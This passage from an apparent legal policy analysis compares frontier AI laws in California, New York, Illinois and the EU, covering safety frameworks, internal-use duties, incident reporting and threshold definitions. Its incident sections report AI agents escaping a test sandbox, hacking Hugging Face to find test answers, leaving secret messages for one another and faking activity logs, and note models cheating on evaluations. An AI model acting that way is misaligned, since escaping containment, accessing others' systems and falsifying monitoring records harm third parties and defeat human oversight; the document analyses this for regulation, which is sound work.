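The separation matters because the duty to comply applies to the legal framework, which is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The disputed entry on misalignment safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent entry, and in it OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risks to "acceptable levels". If the same dispute arose today, it would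 be harder to argue that OpenAI had broken its legal framework. The company could still be liable for a materially false statement about its safeguards, whichever document contained it.

### The EU's treatment of later versions

The EU largely avoids the question of when an updated model becomes a new one, because the Commission's guidelines count a model and later versions built on its pre-training run as one model. A provider can't escape the safety duties by calling an update minor, but it still has to decide whether the update has changed the risks enough to require a new assessment.

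According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the Code of Practice must base decisions on development, release and use on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. They must also maintain appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). A signatory explains in a model report to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines this explanation, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed model on the market.

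This test depends on how a change affects the risks, so a short round of training that removes a model's safeguards can trigger it even if benchmark scores stay the same. New tools can trigger it too. In California, a developer could argue that giving an unchanged model access to the internet modifies the product and not the model.

Signatories also have to review the reports on their most capable models every six months. As OpenAI summarizes the rule, no update is necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer". To claim similar safety under the Code, a company must use at least light tests to compare the model with a suitable reference model, normally one that has already been through the full assessment. It must also have no good reason to expect differences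 between the two to increase the risk.

The hypothetical model whose success rate rose from 40 to 64 percent would probably fail that comparison. Even if none of the monthly updates triggered a new report, the six-month review should catch the accumulated change. The exception for a forthcoming model is easier to exploit, because a company can plan to release a model in three weeks and then postpone it. The company would have to write the report once the plan changed, but by then it would have gained some time.

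The company still judges first whether a change is material and whether two models are similarly safe. Unlike the American states, the EU has an office that receives the reasoning and can ask for more. The public sees less of that reasoning, since signatories send the full reports to the AI Office, whereas California's transparency reports appear on the developer's website. A provider that hasn't signed the Code can comply another way, but it must still assess and reduce its model's risks under the AI Act.

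### Does the duty only move the narrowing?

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and not violate it. If that is all it requires, a skeptic could say that the law only changes where narrowing takes place, because a company that used to interpret its promises narrowly can now write narrow promises into its framework and comply with them.

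A skeptic can point out that after the dispute, OpenAI's legal framework omits the requirement that caused it. The reasons may be innocent, since the company wanted one document for several laws and kept the more detailed policy alongside it. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write fewer of them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a broader form of this criticism, citing the warning by the California governor's expert group that transparency alone is insufficient.

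Defenders of SB 53 can answer that it makes narrowing harder once a company has published its framework. When OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, nobody had the authority to rule on its interpretation of the voluntary commitments. In 2026, if the law covered the framework and the model, the Attorney General could investigate OpenAI's interpretation of its Preparedness Framework and ask a court for penalties. A company can still lower its standards, but it has to publish the change and justify it. Anthropic gave this as a reason for supporting the law, writing that it prevents companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly".

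The law works well against a company that changes its framework or lies about following it, but less well against one that keeps the text and adopts a new interpretation. OpenAI called its note on GPT-5.3-Codex a clarification of what it had always meant. If that is correct, the note was not a material modification, and the 30-day rule did not require OpenAI to publish a separate justification. The state could argue that a note that removes a requirement from the natural meaning of a framework modifies it, whatever the company calls the note. Unless a court or regulator accepts that argument, a company can avoid the 30-day rule by reinterpreting its framework instead of amending it. The company would still risk a lawsuit over its compliance, but the good-faith exception makes it safer to describe an ambiguous promise as kept, so companies have little reason to remove ambiguities before a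 dispute.

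## Internal use and reportable incidents

Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside the company sees it, to write code, run experiments or help prepare its successor. California doesn't require a transparency report during that time, because the company hasn't made the model available to a third party. Other duties already apply, but the public sees very little of what companies submit under them, and the duty to report incidents covers few events. In July 2026, an episode involving two OpenAI models tested how far the reporting duty extends.

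### Duties for models that stay inside the company

In AGORA's text of SB 53, a catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Of these, only deployment involves anyone outside the company, so a model kept inside the company can still pose a catastrophic risk under the act.

A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", a phrase the act doesn't define.

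The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The act doesn't set a minimum number of assessments or say what one must contain. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a company only has to report when it does a risk assessment, it has a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. A developer must carry out any regular assessments promised in its framework, but it writes that framework itself.

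"Internal use" has no definition either. A company could call a safety test part of "development" and leave it out of its summaries, since the summary duty mentions only use. The ordinary meaning of "use" favors the state, because a company that runs a model on a task is using it. But the act lists development and use separately, which gives the company's argument some textual support.

The emergency office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't request them. The act lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena object to limits of this kind because internal assessments are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security. According to the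 California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure rules in September 2025 to answer opponents' concerns.

New York's law will use the same definition of catastrophic risk, which includes development, storage and use (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026). It will likewise require large frontier developers' frameworks to cover internal use.

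### The July 2026 incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no person had instructed them to do this.

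*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background material for a legislative hearing on August 10, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. The intrusion also extended to accounts on several other online services.

In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation with more details, based on access that OpenAI had given them. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

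### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident identically, and Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. The table compares the definition's four categories with what happened in July.

| Reportable incident | Present in July 2026 | Missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights | Both the access to weights and the injury |
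| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | An autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control | Harm on a catastrophic scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Arguably, loss of control | Injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Faked logs and evaded restrictions | Whether the conduct meets every part of the test |

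The second category depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which the July models' conduct meets only in part. A catastrophic risk must involve one of three kinds of conduct, and the models engaged in two of them, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so stolen or corrupted data might count, but nobody has suggested losses close to $1 billion.

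The scale of the harm is part of what makes a risk catastrophic. The state could argue that smaller harm from the same kind of conduct is enough, but that is difficult to reconcile with the text. If an autonomous attack closed a port and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it under this category.

The third category has a much lower injury threshold of one person. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have disputed whether it had lost control of models it could still switch off. The dispute would not have mattered in July, because nobody was hurt.

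### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The fourth category doesn't require harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet one or more of the category's conditions, but they found it far less clear that it met them all. Public reports at that point didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The faked logs considerably strengthen the case for deception. If the agents changed records that OpenAI relied on to monitor them, "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" is a natural description. The statutory test is whether a model used deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring. A court could infer that from what the agents did, without deciding whether a model has intentions in the human sense, even though OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to pass the test and did not intend to deceive anyone.

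The incident also had to happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". In the statute, "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking in a closed environment, so the exception probably doesn't apply. Arnold and Llerena also lean toward this reading. A company might reply that a test encourages every kind of rule-breaking if it removes safeguards and rewards successful attacks. If courts accepted that argument, the exception would cover a large share of what goes wrong in security testing.

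Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet to be showing that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions and the July breach fell far short of mass injury. However, the models did two of the things that the act associates with catastrophe, against a real company and despite their developer's precautions.

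Whether the incident was reportable depends largely on the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, which the act doesn't specify. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed before the test, the incident revealed a significantly higher risk. If the state must show that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage became materially more likely, it has a much harder case. California's instruction to construe the act liberally helps the state, but a company could still conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

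State officials have not publicly analyzed these questions. At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The committee's background material for the hearing described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out the deception category. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this breach was not reportable.

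The office's view does not settle the matter, because only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties, and he has announced an investigation into the hack. If OpenAI should have reported it, the deadline could also be disputed. The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company could claim that it discovers one only when its lawyers conclude that every condition is met. A slow internal investigation would then postpone the deadline. That claim would be harder to make in New York, where the 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

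### Models still in training

An incident is reportable only if it concerns a frontier model, which the act defines as a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could read the past tense to mean that training must be finished. On that reading, a model that broke out of the company's systems halfway through training would not yet be a frontier model, and its conduct could not be a critical safety incident.

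Other parts of the act support the opposite reading. A frontier developer includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold. These words would have little effect if no model qualified until its training had finished. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers development. The better reading is that a model becomes a frontier model once the computation used to train it passes 10^26 operations, even if more training is planned.

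This still leaves a gap for incidents that happen before a training run crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and the model breaks into another company's network after 8 × 10^25. The developer is already a frontier developer because it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. But the model has not yet reached that threshold, so the state would have to argue that a model counts as a frontier model from the start of a run that is meant to cross it. The phrase "initiated the training of a frontier model" gives that argument some support, while "was trained" counts against it. If the argument fails, the act encourages the developer to report the incident but does not require it.

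The point matters more as companies give models tools and long tasks during reinforcement learning, when a model may already be able to attack a computer system. By then pre-training has usually finished and total training compute may be over the threshold, so the narrow reading would depend entirely on the claim that training isn't complete. A company that keeps refining its models could make that claim almost indefinitely.

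The problem is smaller for the July incident than some of the later debate suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so OpenAI could hardly have argued that it had not been trained, though OpenAI might have argued this about the unreleased model. For either model, the state would also have to establish that total training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

### Calls to change the law

News reports mostly treated the incident as outside the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that neither the hack nor similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards had triggered SB 53. It cited Politico's finding that the hack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules. Mission Local reached the same conclusion and added a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. That incident became public only after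 the summer's disclosures, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", but he didn't specify which pathway he meant. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks could have helped prevent such losses of control. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior a "warning shot".

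The comparison with SB 1047 leaves out a later, smaller change to SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the September 2025 amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Without the injury requirement, the loss-of-control category might well have covered the July breach. California could then have received a report on it under SB 53, without the audits that made Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, controversial.

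OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as behavior that "could bypass" an outside organization's defenses and expose its private data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

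This definition would remove the doubt about models still in training. It would also include some near misses, because "could bypass" doesn't require a successful attack. But it wouldn't cover an agent that crashed another company's servers without exposing confidential information, or one that faked its logs and took over part of its developer's own network. The additional cybersecurity rules might help to prevent the second. OpenAI's published request also emphasized monitoring, but a company that monitors its models doesn't necessarily tell the state what it finds, so an amendment would need an express duty to report.

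Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported one expert's view that the proposal could protect the company's lead by hindering competitors and help it look responsible to regulators and investors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, said that large companies might be able to absorb the cost when their competitors could not. OpenAI had described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

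This criticism is stronger against mandatory security measures than against a duty to report. Writing a few pages after a model attacks someone takes little work. Continuously monitoring every training run and evaluation is much more expensive, and a small developer would have to pay for it even if nothing ever went wrong. The gap in the law exists even though OpenAI may well benefit from the proposal.

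Lawmakers do not appear to have amended SB 53's incident rules in the ten days between the request and the end of the legislative session on August 31. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights other AI laws from the session, including a framework for independent audits. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that at an oversight hearing on SB 53 on October 27, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the legislature returned.

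### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
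- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Like most of California's categories, this definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. But the harm can be much smaller. One serious injury is enough even if nobody lost control of a model, and property damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion. The hypothetical attack on a port would almost certainly qualify in Europe.

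The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. The Commission could argue that the intrusion seriously harmed the company's property, or that it exposed personal data and so led to a breach of data-protection duties. Public accounts don't give enough detail about the damage or the data to judge either argument. The definition has no deception category, so faked logs alone wouldn't make an incident reportable. The Code of Practice also gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which suggests that its drafters expected some hacking incidents to qualify.

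It is less clear whether these duties cover a model before it reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so if OpenAI offered it in Europe, the company owed the safety duties throughout the model's life. Those duties would still have applied when OpenAI ran it internally with the filters off, because it was the same model. For the unreleased model, OpenAI could rely on the Act's exclusion for testing before release, unless the model shared a large pre-training run with one already on the market.

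The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked a real company over the open internet. OpenAI could argue that it had planned a closed test and that the models' escape didn't turn it into a real-world one. That reading fits the word "testing" better, since a company normally chooses the conditions of its tests. But it would be awkward for a developer whose containment failed to keep an exemption that a developer who deliberately tested on the internet would lose.

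The Commission began asking questions before settling this point. On July 31 its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect two days later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and "cyber offence" among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

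The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies to have already prepared their documentation and checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission didn't name the recipients.

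A provider can't safely ignore such a request just because it thinks it had no incident to report. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand information about an event that a company hasn't reported. The EU's definition of a serious incident therefore matters less than California's, at least for companies the AI Office already knows about.

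According to Euronews, it was still unclear in October whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If the Commission concludes that it doesn't, the AI Office could still examine how the companies manage the risks of their released models. It would have much less authority over unreleased models, which may be more capable and run with fewer safeguards.

### How high should the bar be?

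A high bar for reporting lets officials with a small staff read every report and lets companies concentrate on stopping an attack instead of documenting it. Minor misconduct is also common in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluations. If developers had to report every attempt, officials could easily miss the important cases. A developer might also test its models less thoroughly if each unpleasant discovery led to a report that could leak or prompt an investigation.

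These reasons support a selective reporting duty, but not a requirement that someone be hurt before it applies. If an AI model kills 50 people, the government will hear about it without a reporting law. Reports are most useful before that happens, when a company knows something nobody else does. The rules are also circular, as Arnold and Llerena describe, because officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public until they have the information a report would give them.

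Voluntary disclosure filled some of the gap in July, but it depended on luck and on OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and announced it first. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. The state would not have learned much more from a report under SB 53, which must include only a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

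Even so, one developer's disclosure can help others find similar incidents. After reading OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three previously unannounced cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Other developers might find similar cases if the state regularly told them, without naming companies, what kinds of failure to look for. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual anonymized findings on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report may omit the July breach, the best-known AI incident of the year, if the office does not change its view of it.

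Arnold and Llerena would require short reports on a wide range of events and longer ones on a narrower group. Companies could send a brief notice first and the details once they had dealt with the problem, and could combine less urgent cases in periodic reports. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they caused no harm. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve co-authors likewise write that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how to sort that information as one of the state's main choices.

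A simple rule would require a report whenever a frontier model, finished or not, gains unauthorized access to a computer system outside the company. Hugging Face could have confirmed from its own records that this had happened, without a theory of deception or an estimate of catastrophic risk. The rule would also have produced few reports. The publicly known cases by early September were the Hugging Face breach, the German website, Anthropic's three incidents and those at Meta. There may be others that companies haven't noticed or disclosed, but a state office could handle many times that number.

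Such a rule would still miss an agent that deceives its developer without leaving the company's network, so the deception category would have to stay. That category would work better without the condition on catastrophic risk, which requires a company to judge how dangerous its own model is before it has to tell anyone. The state would then need a way to exclude trivial deceptions, perhaps by limiting the category to cases in which a model disabled a safeguard or falsified a record that staff used to monitor it.

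## Who can change the definitions

A company can interpret a statutory definition, but only a legislature, or an agency it has authorized, can change the text. The legislature or agency can narrow the definition as well as widen it.

An amendment can exempt more models than any narrow reading of the definitions. If California raised its threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^27, the act would immediately stop covering every model trained with an amount of compute between the two. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will have released 24 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026, but only two above 10^27.

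### California's yearly review

Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A California Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed this power and instead required the Department of Technology to report annually to the legislature. The vetoed SB 1047 also relied on regulations. It would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex.

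The department's task is to recommend "whether and how" to update three definitions. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the section, which gives each definition a goal:

- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

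The department must weigh five matters:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must also align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.
2. Comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell before training or deploying a model that the act will cover it.
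4. How complicated it is to work out who and what the act covers.
5. Whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The last three criteria often conflict, because a developer knows its compute total early but outsiders can't check it, whereas they can check benchmark scores, which come later. The section doesn't rank the criteria. The simplest remedy would be to keep the threshold and make developers near it file their compute totals with the state, but that would be a new duty, and the section provides only for recommendations about definitions.

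The goals could support a higher threshold or a lower one. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", in which more and more developers cross a fixed threshold. On that view, the department should raise the threshold so that the act covers only the leaders. But a model that matches the leaders with 5 × 10^25 operations is also at the frontier, and the current definition excludes it. To cover such a model, the department would have to recommend either a lower threshold or a capability test alongside the higher one.

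The review can't address every gap. It could address a model that two companies trained in turn, because that problem lies in the definition of "frontier developer". The section doesn't call for recommendations on "deploy", "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the dispute over whether the July 2026 breach was reportable falls outside the review. The department also stopped taking comments on June 1, about six weeks before Hugging Face announced the breach.

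As of early December 2026, the first report does not appear to be public. It is due by January 1, 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's tracker of agency reports, lists one every January until 2039. The legislature does not have to vote on any of them. The department cannot amend the act, although Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes it as having "broader regulatory authority".

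Even if California's legislature wanted to change the definitions, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 1, 2028. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to nearly double during 2027. Orrick thinks the thresholds should keep pace with the technology, but that depends on lawmakers acting on the reports almost every year.

### Other proposals in Sacramento

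The legislature doesn't have to wait for the department. On November 18, Governor Newsom released separate recommendations, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards that the state would set for "all AI companies", independent testing throughout development, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

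If lawmakers took "all AI companies" literally, the baseline standards would apply no matter how much computation a company had used, but lawmakers would still need to define an AI company. A hospital chain that fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarize patient notes might or might not count, and its lawyers would argue that it doesn't. Ziosi and co-authors also treat which companies to cover as a question California still has to answer.

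State Senator Josh Becker took another approach in early December, when he announced a bill on the pace of AI development in the video *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The bill would limit how much of their computing power the largest developers can devote to AI that builds more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. The Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter.

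A class limited to five companies can't grow to eighty, and it continues to cover the leaders without an amendment. But it does badly on the criteria SB 53 gives the department. A laboratory in sixth place could enter the class because a competitor slowed down, and it couldn't know before starting a training run whether this would happen. Somebody would also have to measure how fast each company was moving, using figures that most companies keep secret.

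### New York's rewrite

New York changed the definitions in its RAISE Act before they had applied to anyone. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December, objecting in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act. They introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026 and finished passing it on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

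| Element | Text passed in June 2025 | Text signed in March 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only | Narrower |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Same number |
| Training cost | More than $100 million in computing costs | No cost test | Wider |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | Not mentioned | Narrower |
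| Large developer | More than $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | Mixed |
| Deploy | Using a model, or making it available to third parties, with exceptions such as evaluation | Making it available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | Narrower |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original test as combining computation and cost. A model had to meet both requirements, so removing the cost requirement widened the definition. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million and met the old cost requirement. The same run would have failed it if the price had fallen below about $1.44.

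The change from spending to revenue removes some developers from the definition and adds others. A laboratory that spent $140 million on a frontier model and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the old text, but isn't one now. A company with $1 billion in sales that trained such a model for $90 million would have had no duties before, and now has all of them. Morrison Foerster considers the change a narrowing overall, which seems right for the young, well-funded laboratories most likely to reach the compute threshold next.

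The new definition of "deploy" may matter more than either change. Under the June 2025 text, using a model counted as deploying it, so a company whose engineers used an unreleased model in their daily work could have owed the duties attached to deployment. The amended definition requires a third party to be involved, so internal use no longer requires the developer to publish a document about the model.

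Hochul's objection explains only part of this. The "$5 million" figure was not vague, although the distillation clause had other weaknesses, and the amended act added the term "substantially modified", which neither state defines. The wish to match California explains more. A company can now prepare similar documents for both states, but New York also adopted California's gaps, including those that New York's own legislature had closed.

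Section 1429 lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write regulations under the act, a power that no California agency has. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, but the office can't use it to contradict the statute or to settle questions the legislature kept for itself. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down limits on indoor smoking because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to lawmakers.

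The office therefore can't lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, cut the revenue test to $100 million or designate a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model. It probably couldn't count all internal use as deployment either, because the definition requires a third party and the legislature deliberately removed the word that covered use.

The regulator has much more freedom to define terms the act leaves open. It could say how large an improvement makes a model "substantially modified", and require the company to measure that improvement from the last version that had a report. It could also specify how developers must estimate computation, whether synthetic data counts, and whether an affiliate is a third party. A company could challenge any of these rules in court, but it could no longer treat its own reading as the only one.

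### The EU's delegated acts and guidelines

The European Commission can itself amend the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. Article 51(3) lets it do so by delegated act, a binding measure adopted under powers granted by the legislature. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that the article names improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend them. The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52 lets it update the criteria for designation.

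The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. Either can block it, Parliament by a majority of its members and the Council by a qualified majority. If neither does, the act takes effect without a vote in its favor. An ordinary amendment needs both institutions to agree on a text, which usually takes a year or more.

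Raising the European threshold would also do less damage than raising California's. If the Commission moved it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But it would stay in the top class if it had those capabilities, and the Commission could still designate it. The provider would mainly gain by no longer having to prove that the model lacks them.

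Only the Parliament and the Council can change the definitions in Article 3, such as "high-impact capabilities" or "placing on the market". The Commission can't alter them by delegated act, for example to make a private release to foreign partners count as placement.

The Commission's guidelines are even easier to change, because the other institutions have no right to block them. They contain many of the rules that decide close cases, including the treatment of synthetic data, the 30 percent margin for estimates and the one-third rule for modified models. For example, the Commission could replace one third with 15 percent by publishing a new version.

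The Commission can loosen a duty through guidelines more easily than it can tighten one. EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published policy unless it gives good reasons for departing from it, so a company that relies on a generous guideline has a defense. A stricter guideline doesn't bind companies by itself, so a company can ignore it, at some risk, and argue in court that the Act never required so much.

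By early December 2026 the presumption still began at 10^25, and the Commission did not appear to have announced a plan to change it. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which amended other parts of the AI Act, did not change Articles 51 and 52 and does not appear to have changed the providers' duties in Articles 53 to 55. But the EU's legislature was willing to reopen the Act about two years after adopting it, and the next revision could change the definitions.

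### Illinois and the copied definition

In 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315 and became the third state with a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Center for Data Innovation reports that SB 315's definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident match California's.

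Like New York before it, Illinois copied California's words instead of referring to California's statute, so if California changes its threshold, the other two states keep theirs until their own legislatures act. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer at 3 × 10^26 that does business in all three states would fall outside California's act but still owe a transparency report in New York, so the public would lose little. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 instead, developers with models between 10^25 and 10^26 would have to report there even though the other states hadn't changed their thresholds.

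A company that operates nationwide therefore has to report if it meets the widest definition in force. This gives the laws some protection from lobbying, since a company that wants to avoid reporting has to get the definitions narrowed in three states. It also gives the industry a strong reason to seek a single federal change.

The protection is weaker for gaps the three laws share. All three leave out the same incidents, so each legislature would have to fix the definition separately, or one would have to go first and accept complaints about inconsistency. OpenAI's proposal to extend incident rules to models in training, for example, was addressed only to California.

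### Pressure from Washington

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt a state law expressly, and courts sometimes find that a federal statute or regulation does so by implication. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute preempting the state frontier laws, and no court appears to have set one aside.

The attempts so far have come from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three:

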